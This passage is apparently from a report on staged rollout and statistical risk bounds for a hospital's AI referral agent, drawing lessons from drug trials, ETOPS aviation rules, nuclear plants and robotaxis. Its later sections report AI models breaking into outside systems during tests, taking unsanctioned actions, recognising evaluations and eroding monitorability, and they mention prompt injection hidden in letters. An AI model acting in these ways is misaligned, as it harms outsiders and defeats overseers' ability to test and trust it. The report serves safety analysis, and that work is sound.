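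While a proposed trial is on hold, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is already running, no new subjects may join, and those taking the drug should stop unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their own safety. A similar exception would matter at the hospital, where switching off an agent overnight could leave thousands of bookings half-processed. The hold order specifies which studies it covers, and FDA guidance distinguishes complete holds from partial ones.

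To get the hold lifted, the company must correct the deficiency or otherwise satisfy the FDA. Once the company has sent a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped, although a new trial may begin if the FDA doesn't respond. If every trial of a drug stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five inactive years it may terminate the application. The hospital could set a similar expiry date, because a deferral is effectively a refusal if nobody is working to end it.

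### One volunteer before the rest

A trial approved by a regulator can still expose too many people at once. This happened in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells, in London in March 2006. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs the events.

The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved the trial about a month after receiving the application, and an ethics committee also approved it. Everyone involved knew that the drug might set off a cytokine storm, a violent release of immune signalling molecules. The risk was described as low but impossible to exclude in a response to the ethics committee on the developer's notepaper. The MHRA's medical assessor didn't question the time between dosing volunteers or the time needed to get immune test results.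 The committee asked about payment and screening for tuberculosis and HIV, but not about the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

On 13 March, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The first drug infusion began at 08.00 and the sixth at 09.00. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after dosing, and by midnight all six men needed intensive care. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reported that they suffered multiple organ failure. All six survived.

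The drug caused the reaction, but the dosing timetable is why six men suffered it. Even a three-hour wait after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five, but only if he had received the drug. One of the first four volunteers was to receive a placebo, so there was a one in four chance that the first man would get it and the wait would reveal nothing. A hospital that starts its agent at one quiet site runs the same risk, because urgent referrals may be too rare there to show how the agent handles them.

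Sources disagree about whether better testing would have prevented the disaster. The MHRA held that the reaction was "not predicted from apparently adequate pre-clinical testing", as PharmaTimes reported in *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. A later review, *TGN1412*, counts the low-level cytokine release in monkeys as a warning, considers the tests on human cells insufficient, and concludes that a starting dose derived from animal results was dangerously wrong. Dosing one person at a time would have been better in either case, since it protects people from both testing mistakes and unforeseeable reactions.

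A British government panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, recommended that in comparable trials only one person should get the first dose. According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, the panel wanted enough time for adverse reactions to develop before anyone else was dosed. The Royal Statistical Society's working party went further, recommending that the protocol state and justify the interval between doses, and that volunteers receive the drug together only if the company has shown that the risk is low enough. The working party also wanted precautions for any drug that is the first of its class, even if no one has identified a specific danger.

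European guidance now covers *sentinel dosing*, in which one person receives a dose before the rest of the group. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in another early trial, in Rennes in 2016. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes this history. The revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* calls for precautions in proportion to both the uncertainty about a drug and its known risks.

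Before the trial starts, the company writes a plan that sets the starting dose, the largest permitted increase between groups, and a maximum exposure. Regulators then assess the plan. The trial moves to a higher dose after the previous group's data are reviewed against criteria already in the protocol, and a company that wants to depart from those criteria must submit an amendment. The size of each increase should depend partly on how reliably doctors can detect a harmful effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. The agency also warns against compromising safety for speed or logistical convenience. The TGN1412 information sheet had told volunteers that dosing times would be staggered "for practical reasons".

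For the hospital, this suggests that the gap between the first site and the second should depend on how long a mistake takes to surface. A wrong appointment time surfaces within days, when the patient turns up. A misfiled cancer referral might go unnoticed for months, so a week's head start at the first site would offer almost no protection against that error. The group could shorten the wait by auditing every urgent referral the agent handles, much as researchers take blood samples instead of waiting for a volunteer to feel ill.

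### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore limits how far these aircraft may fly from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flying time on one engine. The basic limit for airlines is 60 minutes. Permission to exceed it is called ETOPS, for extended operations.

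The FAA gradually raised its limit on how far, in flying time, twin-engine planes may be from an airport, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In 1985, when airlines wanted to fly twin-engine planes from the United States to Europe, it allowed 120 minutes, and in 1988 it allowed 180. In 2000 it added 207 minutes in the North Pacific for flights that couldn't stay within 180. The 2007 rule allowed more than 240 minutes on certain remote routes, mostly across the southern oceans.

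The evidence for each extension was how often crews had to shut down engines in flight. As of September 2026, *Appendix K to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the maximum rates in the table below, averaged over twelve months across all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine. The last column adds a rough calculation of how often both engines would fail if they failed independently. It multiplies the chance per hour that either engine stops by the chance that the other then stops before landing.

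| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour at the farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes (here 330) | 0.01 | 1 in 910 million |

The calculated risk falls down the table even though the diversions get longer, because the chance of a double failure depends on the square of the shutdown rate but only on the first power of the diversion time. At a rate of 0.05, flights up to 330 minutes from an airport would have a risk of about 1 in 36 million. The FAA was therefore not simply accepting more danger as airlines asked for longer routes. (A manufacturer with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get approval for 120 minutes, but only with a list of fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.)

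The standard route to approval requires at least 250,000 engine-hours in service, although the FAA may accept fewer if other evidence compensates. At the 180-minute rate, that many hours would produce five shutdowns on average. An engine with twice the permitted rate would still have about a 7% chance of recording five or fewer. The FAA partly makes up for this small sample by requiring the manufacturer to list the circumstances and causes of each shutdown and of each case where an engine kept running but failed to give the thrust the crew wanted. The manufacturer must generally also show that it has an effective remedy for each.

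The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. Before 2007, an airline normally needed twelve months' experience with an aircraft before flying it up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another twelve months before going to 180. As of August 2026, *Appendix P to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline that wants to go beyond 240 minutes to have operated for 24 consecutive months at 180 or more, including twelve at 240 with the same aircraft. Similarly, even if the hospital's supplier has run the agent safely elsewhere, that doesn't show that this group's clerks can supervise it.

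The airline keeps flying within its current limit until a longer one is approved. Even after approval, some of the longest limits apply only to certain flights. An airline may use the 207-minute limit only when no suitable airport is available within 180 minutes, for instance because of a volcanic eruption or bad weather. It must tell the crew why it chose the route and count how often it uses the limit.

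The FAA uses shutdown rates more cautiously when deciding whether to take a permission away, because a single shutdown can sharply raise a small fleet's rate. In its example, an airline flies 100 twin-engine aircraft for ten hours a day each, which adds up to 730,000 engine-hours a year. That airline could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed that rate after one shutdown and stay above it for a year, however good its maintenance.

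The shutdown rate limits for an airline's own fleet are therefore looser: 0.05 for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180, and 0.02 beyond that on most routes. An airline that exceeds its limit must review its whole operation and report within 30 days, under *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA says it won't revoke an approval just because of a high rate, but it may shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw the approval if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem at the airline behind a run of shutdowns.

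According to the FAA, the program also made engines more reliable. Before 1985, the agency considered a shutdown rate of 0.02 the best the industry could achieve. By 2007, rates were 0.01 or lower, after manufacturers and airlines worked to remove the causes of shutdowns. Meanwhile, flights beyond the basic limit had grown from under 1,000 a month to over 1,000 a day. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to find faults, since each improvement in the record opened more routes.

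The weakness in all these calculations is the assumption that engines fail independently. In 2018, that assumption proved wrong for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Vibration at high thrust could crack certain compressor blades. If one engine failed, the crew would normally increase thrust on the other and might keep it high for hours. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that this would significantly raise the chance of losing the second engine, especially if its blades already had cracks.

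At a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, a healthy second engine has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of failing during a 330-minute diversion. If the vibration raised that chance to 1 in 100, the risk of losing both engines would be about 180 times the risk calculated by treating the failures as independent. Many copies of one AI agent can also fail together, so multiplying their individual error rates can greatly underestimate the risk.

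The FAA cut the ETOPS limit for the affected aircraft from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). It didn't wait for public comment, and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. Because of the fault, the directive also restricted weight, since a lighter aircraft needs less thrust to stay up on one engine. With no icing forecast, the maximum planned weight at which one version of the 787-9 could enter the remote part of a route ranged from 499,000 pounds in cool air to 428,400 in much warmer air. The flight wasn't allowed if the air was warmer still. Aircraft with three other versions of the engine lost their ETOPS permission completely.

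The FAA did not ground the 787s, which could still fly closer to airports. It estimated the cost at $85 an aircraft for an hour's work on the manual, but changing routes would have cost an affected airline more. About a year later, the FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement* reports that engines with redesigned blades could return to the full 330 minutes.

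Waiting for 250,000 hours of service would be awkward for a completely new aircraft, so the FAA introduced another route with the Boeing 777. A manufacturer using "early ETOPS" must show that it has removed the faults that caused problems in its earlier aircraft. It must also run long test flights with one engine off, take a tested engine completely apart, and report and resolve every relevant problem. A combined route requires 15,000 engine-hours and most of this work. Both routes depend on the new aircraft resembling older ones closely enough for the older aircraft's faults to be informative.

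### Reactors with a safety system out of order

A nuclear plant can become less safe without having an accident. If one of its two backup generators breaks down, the reactor still runs normally, but the plant now depends on the other generator if it loses outside power. US rules require the operators to act at this point, before anything else goes wrong.

A reactor's *limiting conditions for operation* are the minimum equipment and performance needed to run it safely. Under *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 2026, a plant that fails to meet one must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy already permitted in its technical specifications, which are part of its operating licence. The time limits are in those specifications, not in the regulation. A common limit for one broken backup generator is 72 hours. If the operators can't fix it in that time, they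 typically have another 6 hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 to bring the plant to a cold shutdown.

The time limit follows from the safety principle that a plant should survive the failure of any single component. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in a 1980 letter that the conditions preserve this ability by requiring every redundant part of a safety system to work. While one part is broken, the plant lacks that protection, so the time limit restricts how long it can operate that way.

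Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and its remaining generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. The chance of both happening during a 72-hour repair is about 4 in a million. If managers let the repair take a year, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000, even though the equipment is the same.

The plant's own operators make the decision, and they don't have to debate whether the situation is serious because they agreed the remedy with the regulator in advance. Once they have restored the equipment, they can carry on. But if the reactor exceeds a *safety limit*, which protects the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity, the plant must shut down and only the Commission can authorize a restart. An institution might reasonably do the same with an AI agent. A supervisor could restore normal service after an absent reviewer returns, but someone outside the project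 would have to approve a restart after a serious failure.

The regulation also has a useful test for what deserves a limiting condition. Four kinds of thing qualify:

1. instruments in the control room that detect serious deterioration in the barrier holding the reactor's coolant
2. conditions that the plant's accident analysis takes for granted at the start
3. equipment that must work to limit an accident
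4. anything that experience or a risk assessment has shown to matter for public safety

The second kind is the easiest to overlook in an AI deployment. The hospital's case for restricted use assumes no more than 600 actions a day and four clerks able to check 150 each. If two clerks are ill, that assumption is false, even though the agent is working as before. A limiting condition would cut the agent's daily limit to 300 actions that morning without a meeting. The first and third kinds would cover the agent's activity log and the switch that stops it.

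This only works if people know when a condition isn't met, so the specifications also require regular tests and inspections. The best-known example of how that can fail is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When the main supply of water to the steam generators stopped, the backup pumps started as intended, but valves on both backup lines were closed. The plant's specifications required two working backup lines, but it had been running with none, and nobody in the control room had noticed. The operators took about eight minutes to discover the closed valves. Investigators concluded that this delay had little effect on the final damage, which came mostly from a relief valve that stuck open and from the operators' response to it.

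### Driverless cars in California

California permits driverless cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a trained driver in the car, another for testing without a driver, and a third for deployment to the public. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

The DMV can suspend a permit if it finds that a company's cars aren't safe on public roads or that the company has misrepresented safety information. It can do so immediately if the danger is serious enough. Both grounds came up in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

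On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, but that poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The employees hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

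Cruise could still test with a driver in the car, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage instead of stopping its work. The DMV set no end date. It told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve reinstatement until it was satisfied. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service in California.

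Returning to the previous stage is a sensible response to a failure because people already know how to run that stage, but they must still have the means to do so. Cruise could put drivers back in its cars, but the hospital might no longer employ the clerks it would need.

California's staged permits remained in place in 2026. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine. In 2025 the DMV also proposed giving itself options short of suspension, such as limiting the size of a company's fleet or where and how fast its cars may drive. A regulator that can only stop a company's service may hesitate to do so over a moderate problem.

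### What carries over to general-purpose AI

ETOPS is the most attractive of these models for AI because it expands use as evidence accumulates, but it is also the hardest to copy. In aviation, an engine shutdown is unmistakable, and one hour at cruising altitude is much like another. At full volume, the hospital's agent would take 250,000 actions in about nine weeks, half the time the FAA's example fleet of 100 aircraft would need to log as many engine-hours. But most of those actions would be routine bookings, which would provide little evidence about urgent referrals. The hospital also cannot count a misfiled referral until someone discovers it.

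Deciding what to count is even harder for a general-purpose assistant. Its users choose its tasks, so an error rate measured on last month's tasks may not apply to this month's. An institution can partly fix this by approving specific uses instead of the assistant as a whole. The closest equivalent to an airframe and engine is a particular version of the model together with its instructions, its tools, one type of task and the people checking it. The hospital could then keep a separate record for referrals at one site, and a good record on bookings would not count towards it.

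The record would also have to account for updates. Under the ETOPS rules, manufacturers must address any problems in the systems they change, and if they introduce a completely new engine, they must examine every aspect of its installation. An AI company may replace the model behind a product every few months, so a twelve-month average could cover several different models. Restarting the count after every update would be stricter, but a version might be replaced before there was enough evidence about it. Ignoring updates would be worse, because it would credit a new model with the reliability of an old one.

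Early ETOPS relies on tests and knowledge of past faults instead of a long service record. This works for aircraft because engineers usually understand why an engine failed and can take the next one apart to see whether the fault is gone. Nobody can yet inspect a large language model with comparable confidence. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas engines don't perform better because they are on a test stand. Tests before deployment therefore deserve less weight for AI than for aircraft, and closely supervised early use deserves more. The number of failure-free tasks needed to support a given claim must be calculated separately.

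The other rules need far less data, so they are most useful while the statistics are poor. An institution doesn't have to know an agent's error rate to refuse an application with missing information, start with one site, or reduce the workload when reviewers are away.

Unlike all these industries, the hospital would also have no outside regulator. A drug company can't lift its own clinical hold, and an airline can't approve its own 180-minute routes. In most organizations, the managers who want an AI agent would also decide whether it has met the conditions for wider use. The hospital could give that decision to its patient-safety director and require the director's written approval before a restriction ends, so that a missed deadline or an unanswered email leaves the restriction in place. The director would need direct access to the agent's logs and to the clerks. A director who saw only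 the project team's summary would depend on that team much as the DMV depended on Cruise for its first view of the crash.

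## Checking whether the worst outcomes can be bounded

Before signing, the patient-safety director needs to know whether the trial shows that the referral agent's worst errors are rare enough. That requires an upper bound that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed, given the evidence.

The director starts by defining one harm precisely enough that two people looking at the same case would agree on whether it happened. "The agent mishandles a referral" is too vague, but "the agent files as routine a referral that the GP marked urgent" is precise enough. The director then establishes the exposure, which is 50,000 urgent referrals a year across the six sites. Before anyone sees the results, the group decides how many such errors it would tolerate in a year and writes the number down. An audit of old referrals would help the group decide by showing how many the clerks misfile. Suppose the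 group settles on five a year, or one in 10,000. The director can then ask whether the evidence supports an error rate that low.

### What a clean record proves

If the agent misfiles each urgent referral with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets through *n* referrals without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Analysts usually rule out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

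upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 such tests the bound is about 0.3%, so the system could still fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

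| Clean tests | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Misfiled referrals a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.05 |

The hospital's trial covered 500 urgent referrals, one-sixtieth of the number needed. The group shouldn't expect 299 misfiled referrals, and the true number may well be zero. "95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the agent is safe.

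To show that *N* uses will bring at most *T* failures on average, testers need about 3*N*/*T* tests without a failure. To show that the average will be less than one failure, they need at least about three times as many of these tests as there will be uses in deployment.

The trial would take 15 years to reach 30,000 urgent referrals at its current pace. The group could instead run the agent on 30,000 archived letters in a few days without risk to patients, which is probably its best option at this stage. One misfiled letter would raise the number needed to about 47,000, and two would raise it to about 63,000. The group could also fix the fault, but it would then have to start counting again because the earlier results came from a different agent.

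Some harms are unacceptable even once, so the group has to limit the probability that they happen at all. To keep that probability below 1% over a million actions, the rate must be at most one in 100 million. Showing this by testing takes 300 million actions without such a harm, which is 300 years of work for the agent at its full volume of a million actions a year.

### When a task takes several steps

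An agent may take twenty steps to handle one referral, so counting each step as a test can understate the risk that a whole task fails. If 1,000 steps pass without a failure, that only bounds the failure rate per step at 0.3%, which allows almost 6% of twenty-step tasks to fail. The 6% figure assumes that steps fail independently.

Agents can leave an early mistake uncorrected until the whole task fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run and showed its effects much later. In 72% of the runs, the log held evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In another published run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account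 "Alex Turner", wrote to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test of single steps could easily miss this kind of failure. Because the paper studied only failed runs, its figures don't measure how often agents fail, but they are a good reason to count whole tasks rather than single steps.

The calculation changes again when the danger is that an agent will succeed at a harmful task, such as finding a password, copying patient records, sending them out and deleting the log. Evaluators often split such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and let it try a few times. If every attempt fails, the result is called a "clean sheet".

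Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) showed in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a record with no successes proves less if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. They took a published record in which two of Google's Gemini models had each failed ten times at each of four milestones. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, they calculated how many attempts such a model could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

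Forty failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone, because an agent with that rate would fail all forty tries 2.5% of the time. If the agent goes back to the start after each failure, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Its chance of finishing is about 0.8% in ten attempts and above 1% in eleven, and it would almost certainly finish in 169.

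More generally, with *k* milestones, *B* attempts and a small success rate *p*, the risk is roughly

*B* × *p*^*k* if failures erase progress, and (*B* × *p*)^*k* / *k*! if they don't.

With four milestones, doubling the attempts doubles the first figure but multiplies the second by 16. To hold the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed test attempts in the first case and 16 million in the second.

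An institution has some control over whether a new attempt can build on a failed one. If a hospital wipes its agent's memory, files and saved passwords after each task, a failed attempt leaves little behind. An agent that keeps a notes file from week to week can continue where it stopped, and so can an outsider who is manipulating it.

All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption: at every point in real use, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test. The tests don't check this. The assumption fails if the prepared states differ from those the agent reaches by itself, if the agent learns between attempts, or if one hidden condition makes every milestone easy. For example, suppose one hospital in ten has a leaked administrator password that makes both steps of a two-step attack succeed. Separate tests of each step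 at randomly chosen hospitals would find a 10% success rate for each, which suggests a 1% risk for the attack, but the true risk is 10% because both steps succeed at the same hospitals. The figures also hold only if no other route leads to the same harm.

### Why a correct calculation can give a false bound

Testers count a failure as a success if they don't notice it. If they catch only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*), so missing half of the failures doubles the testing required. Reviewers can also overlook some of the records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then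 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because most of those transcripts came from settings where the model had little chance to reach an outside system.

Tests can also contain the wrong mix of cases. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about robots and driverless cars, defines residual risk as the failure rate averaged over the situations a system will actually meet. Simulations replace those situations with estimates and may understate the risk. If only 20 of the hospital's 500 urgent referrals were scanned handwritten letters, the bound for such letters is about 14%, however well the agent did on the rest. At a rural site that receives 2,000 of them a year, the agent could misfile almost 280. The archive test therefore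 needs enough letters of each difficult kind, and the director should be suspicious of any overall figure.

The opposite mistake is to apply a bad result to a product that works differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A test without internet access couldn't have harmed outsiders and might have revealed no problem, but 9 in 43 isn't the failure rate of the public product either.

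A system's average performance is a poor guide to how it will perform against an adversary. He et al. distinguish conditions that don't depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that respond to it, and suggest assuming a reasonable worst case for the second kind. For example, someone who wants the referral agent to reveal patient records can hide instructions in a letter, try a hundred wordings and keep using the one that works. Testing the agent on a hundred thousand ordinary letters would include none of those wordings.

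Shared causes can weaken a bound even more, because they reduce the number of independent tests. Suppose the agent's only fault is that a changed priority code makes it misfile a whole day's urgent referrals, about 200. If this happens once in 40 years, the average is five a year, which is what the group said it would tolerate. But the group would have to watch for 120 years without a failure to show that the rate is that low. Thirty thousand archived letters in the same format count as one test of this fault, or arguably none, since the format never changed. It makes more sense to test the agent by changing the format on purpose.

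Waiting for the agent to complete 3 million actions is also impractical, because the supplier will almost certainly replace the model first. It would take three working years at full volume and 20 at 600 actions a day.

Finally, a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way outside it. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or would otherwise have misbehaved. But a cautious analyst who wants to know how the model acts when it suspects nothing could use only 40 of every 1,000 cases. If all 40 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were usable and clean.

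More tests of the same kind would help very slowly. Archived letters probably look less like a test than a contrived ethical dilemma does, and the hospital can compare the agent's errors on them with the errors clerks catch in live work. A large gap would be a warning, while a small one would be reassuring about ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about deliberate deception, which would presumably be rarer and better hidden. Deception is also getting harder to catch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

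### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were adopting computerized flight controls. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Showing at 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

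Redundancy doesn't get around this. As with aircraft engines, multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives the chance that both will fail only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers can't establish that independence without the kind of testing they were trying to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their rule of thumb is that, without other grounds for confidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. A year without failure therefore gives some reason to expect another, but almost no reason to expect a century without failure. Anyone who claims more must be relying on other knowledge, such as knowledge of the system's design, and should say what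 it is.

Testing AI is still useful despite these results. An ordinary test budget is enough to establish failure rates of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Those rates are low enough for many office tasks, but not where a failure could cause harm that an institution can't tolerate even once.

*Extreme-value methods* can stretch the evidence a little further by using the size of small failures as well as their number. Engineers use them to estimate floods larger than any on record. An analyst picks a high threshold and fits a standard curve to the amounts *y* by which observations exceed it:

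probability that the excess is more than *y* = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *σ* is the scale of the excesses and *ξ* is the fatness of the tail. (When *ξ* is positive, 1/*ξ* is the *a* of the earlier fat-tail formula. At *ξ* = 0 the curve becomes an ordinary exponential.)

Suppose the agent delayed 50 of 5,000 referrals by more than two days, and the scale is one day. With only 50 such delays, the margin of error on *ξ* is about 0.3, so an estimate of 0.2 is compatible with values from roughly 0 to 0.5. The table projects this example to 50,000 referrals a year.

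| Tail fatness *ξ* | Delays over 5 days, per year | Delays over 30 days, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | Practically none |
| 0.2 | 48 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 2.2 |

The method gives a usable estimate of how often five-day delays would occur, because they are not much longer than the longest delays in the trial. For thirty-day delays, the estimates range from never to twice a year. The method also requires failures that vary in size, so it doesn't work for misfiled referrals, since a referral is either misfiled or not. A curve fitted to small delays also can't predict the effect of a changed priority code, because that failure has a different cause.

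### When an argument has to replace the count

When nobody can run enough tests, an institution can make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something people can check.

The hospital could argue, for instance, that the agent can't cancel urgent referrals. Its account lacks the permission, none of its other tools can cancel anything, and nobody can add the permission without the director's signature. Checking this might take an afternoon. The argument would give stronger assurance than a record of 300 million actions without a failure, because it depends on how the booking system works and applies whatever the agent tries to do.

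The weakness is that every supporting claim has to be true. If the director is 95% sure of each of five claims, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%. A safety case can't support a risk estimate of one in a million if its author is only 95% sure of a claim it depends on.

Claims about containment can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that a gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. So someone should test the containment repeatedly, not just inspect its settings once.

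AI developers face a harder version of the problem because they have to argue about what a model is disposed to do as well as what it can reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest attempts. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend, makes eight claims. Much of the argument depends on the first, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities that would let them evade the company's checks. For example, Anthropic had seen no severe, widespread misalignment in its earlier models, but that is reassuring only if those models couldn't have hidden it. The company lists this dependence among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

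In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

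A reader can consistently accept the conclusion and reject most of the argument, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe doesn't need trustworthy aims, just as an agent without permission to cancel doesn't need good judgement about cancelling. But the doubt about detection is serious, because if Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous model, "low" is an informed judgement and not an upper bound. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

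METR has reached similar conclusions about other reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found parts of the argument weak and relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Six weeks without a major incident show only that such incidents happen less than about once every two weeks. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risks of AI automating AI research.

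An argument from limited capability also stops holding as models improve, and it may be hard to tell when. The commentary on the August report points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated. Once models score near the top of a test, the test can no longer show that their ability is below a dangerous level. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

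For now, outsiders can often do little more than compare judgements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that readers can judge it for themselves. A hospital should ask its supplier for the same evidence, because a list of tests, failures and model versions might help to bound the risk, while a statement that the agent "passed rigorous safety testing" can't.

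### A test for "not bounded"

A count or a safety case bounds a risk only if the evidence would probably look different were the risk above the tolerable level. The 5% rule defines "probably" exactly for counts, but for a safety case, someone who didn't write the argument has to judge.

The director can record a risk as not bounded if any of these statements is true:

1. Nobody wrote down the harm, the total exposure and the tolerable number of events before seeing the results.
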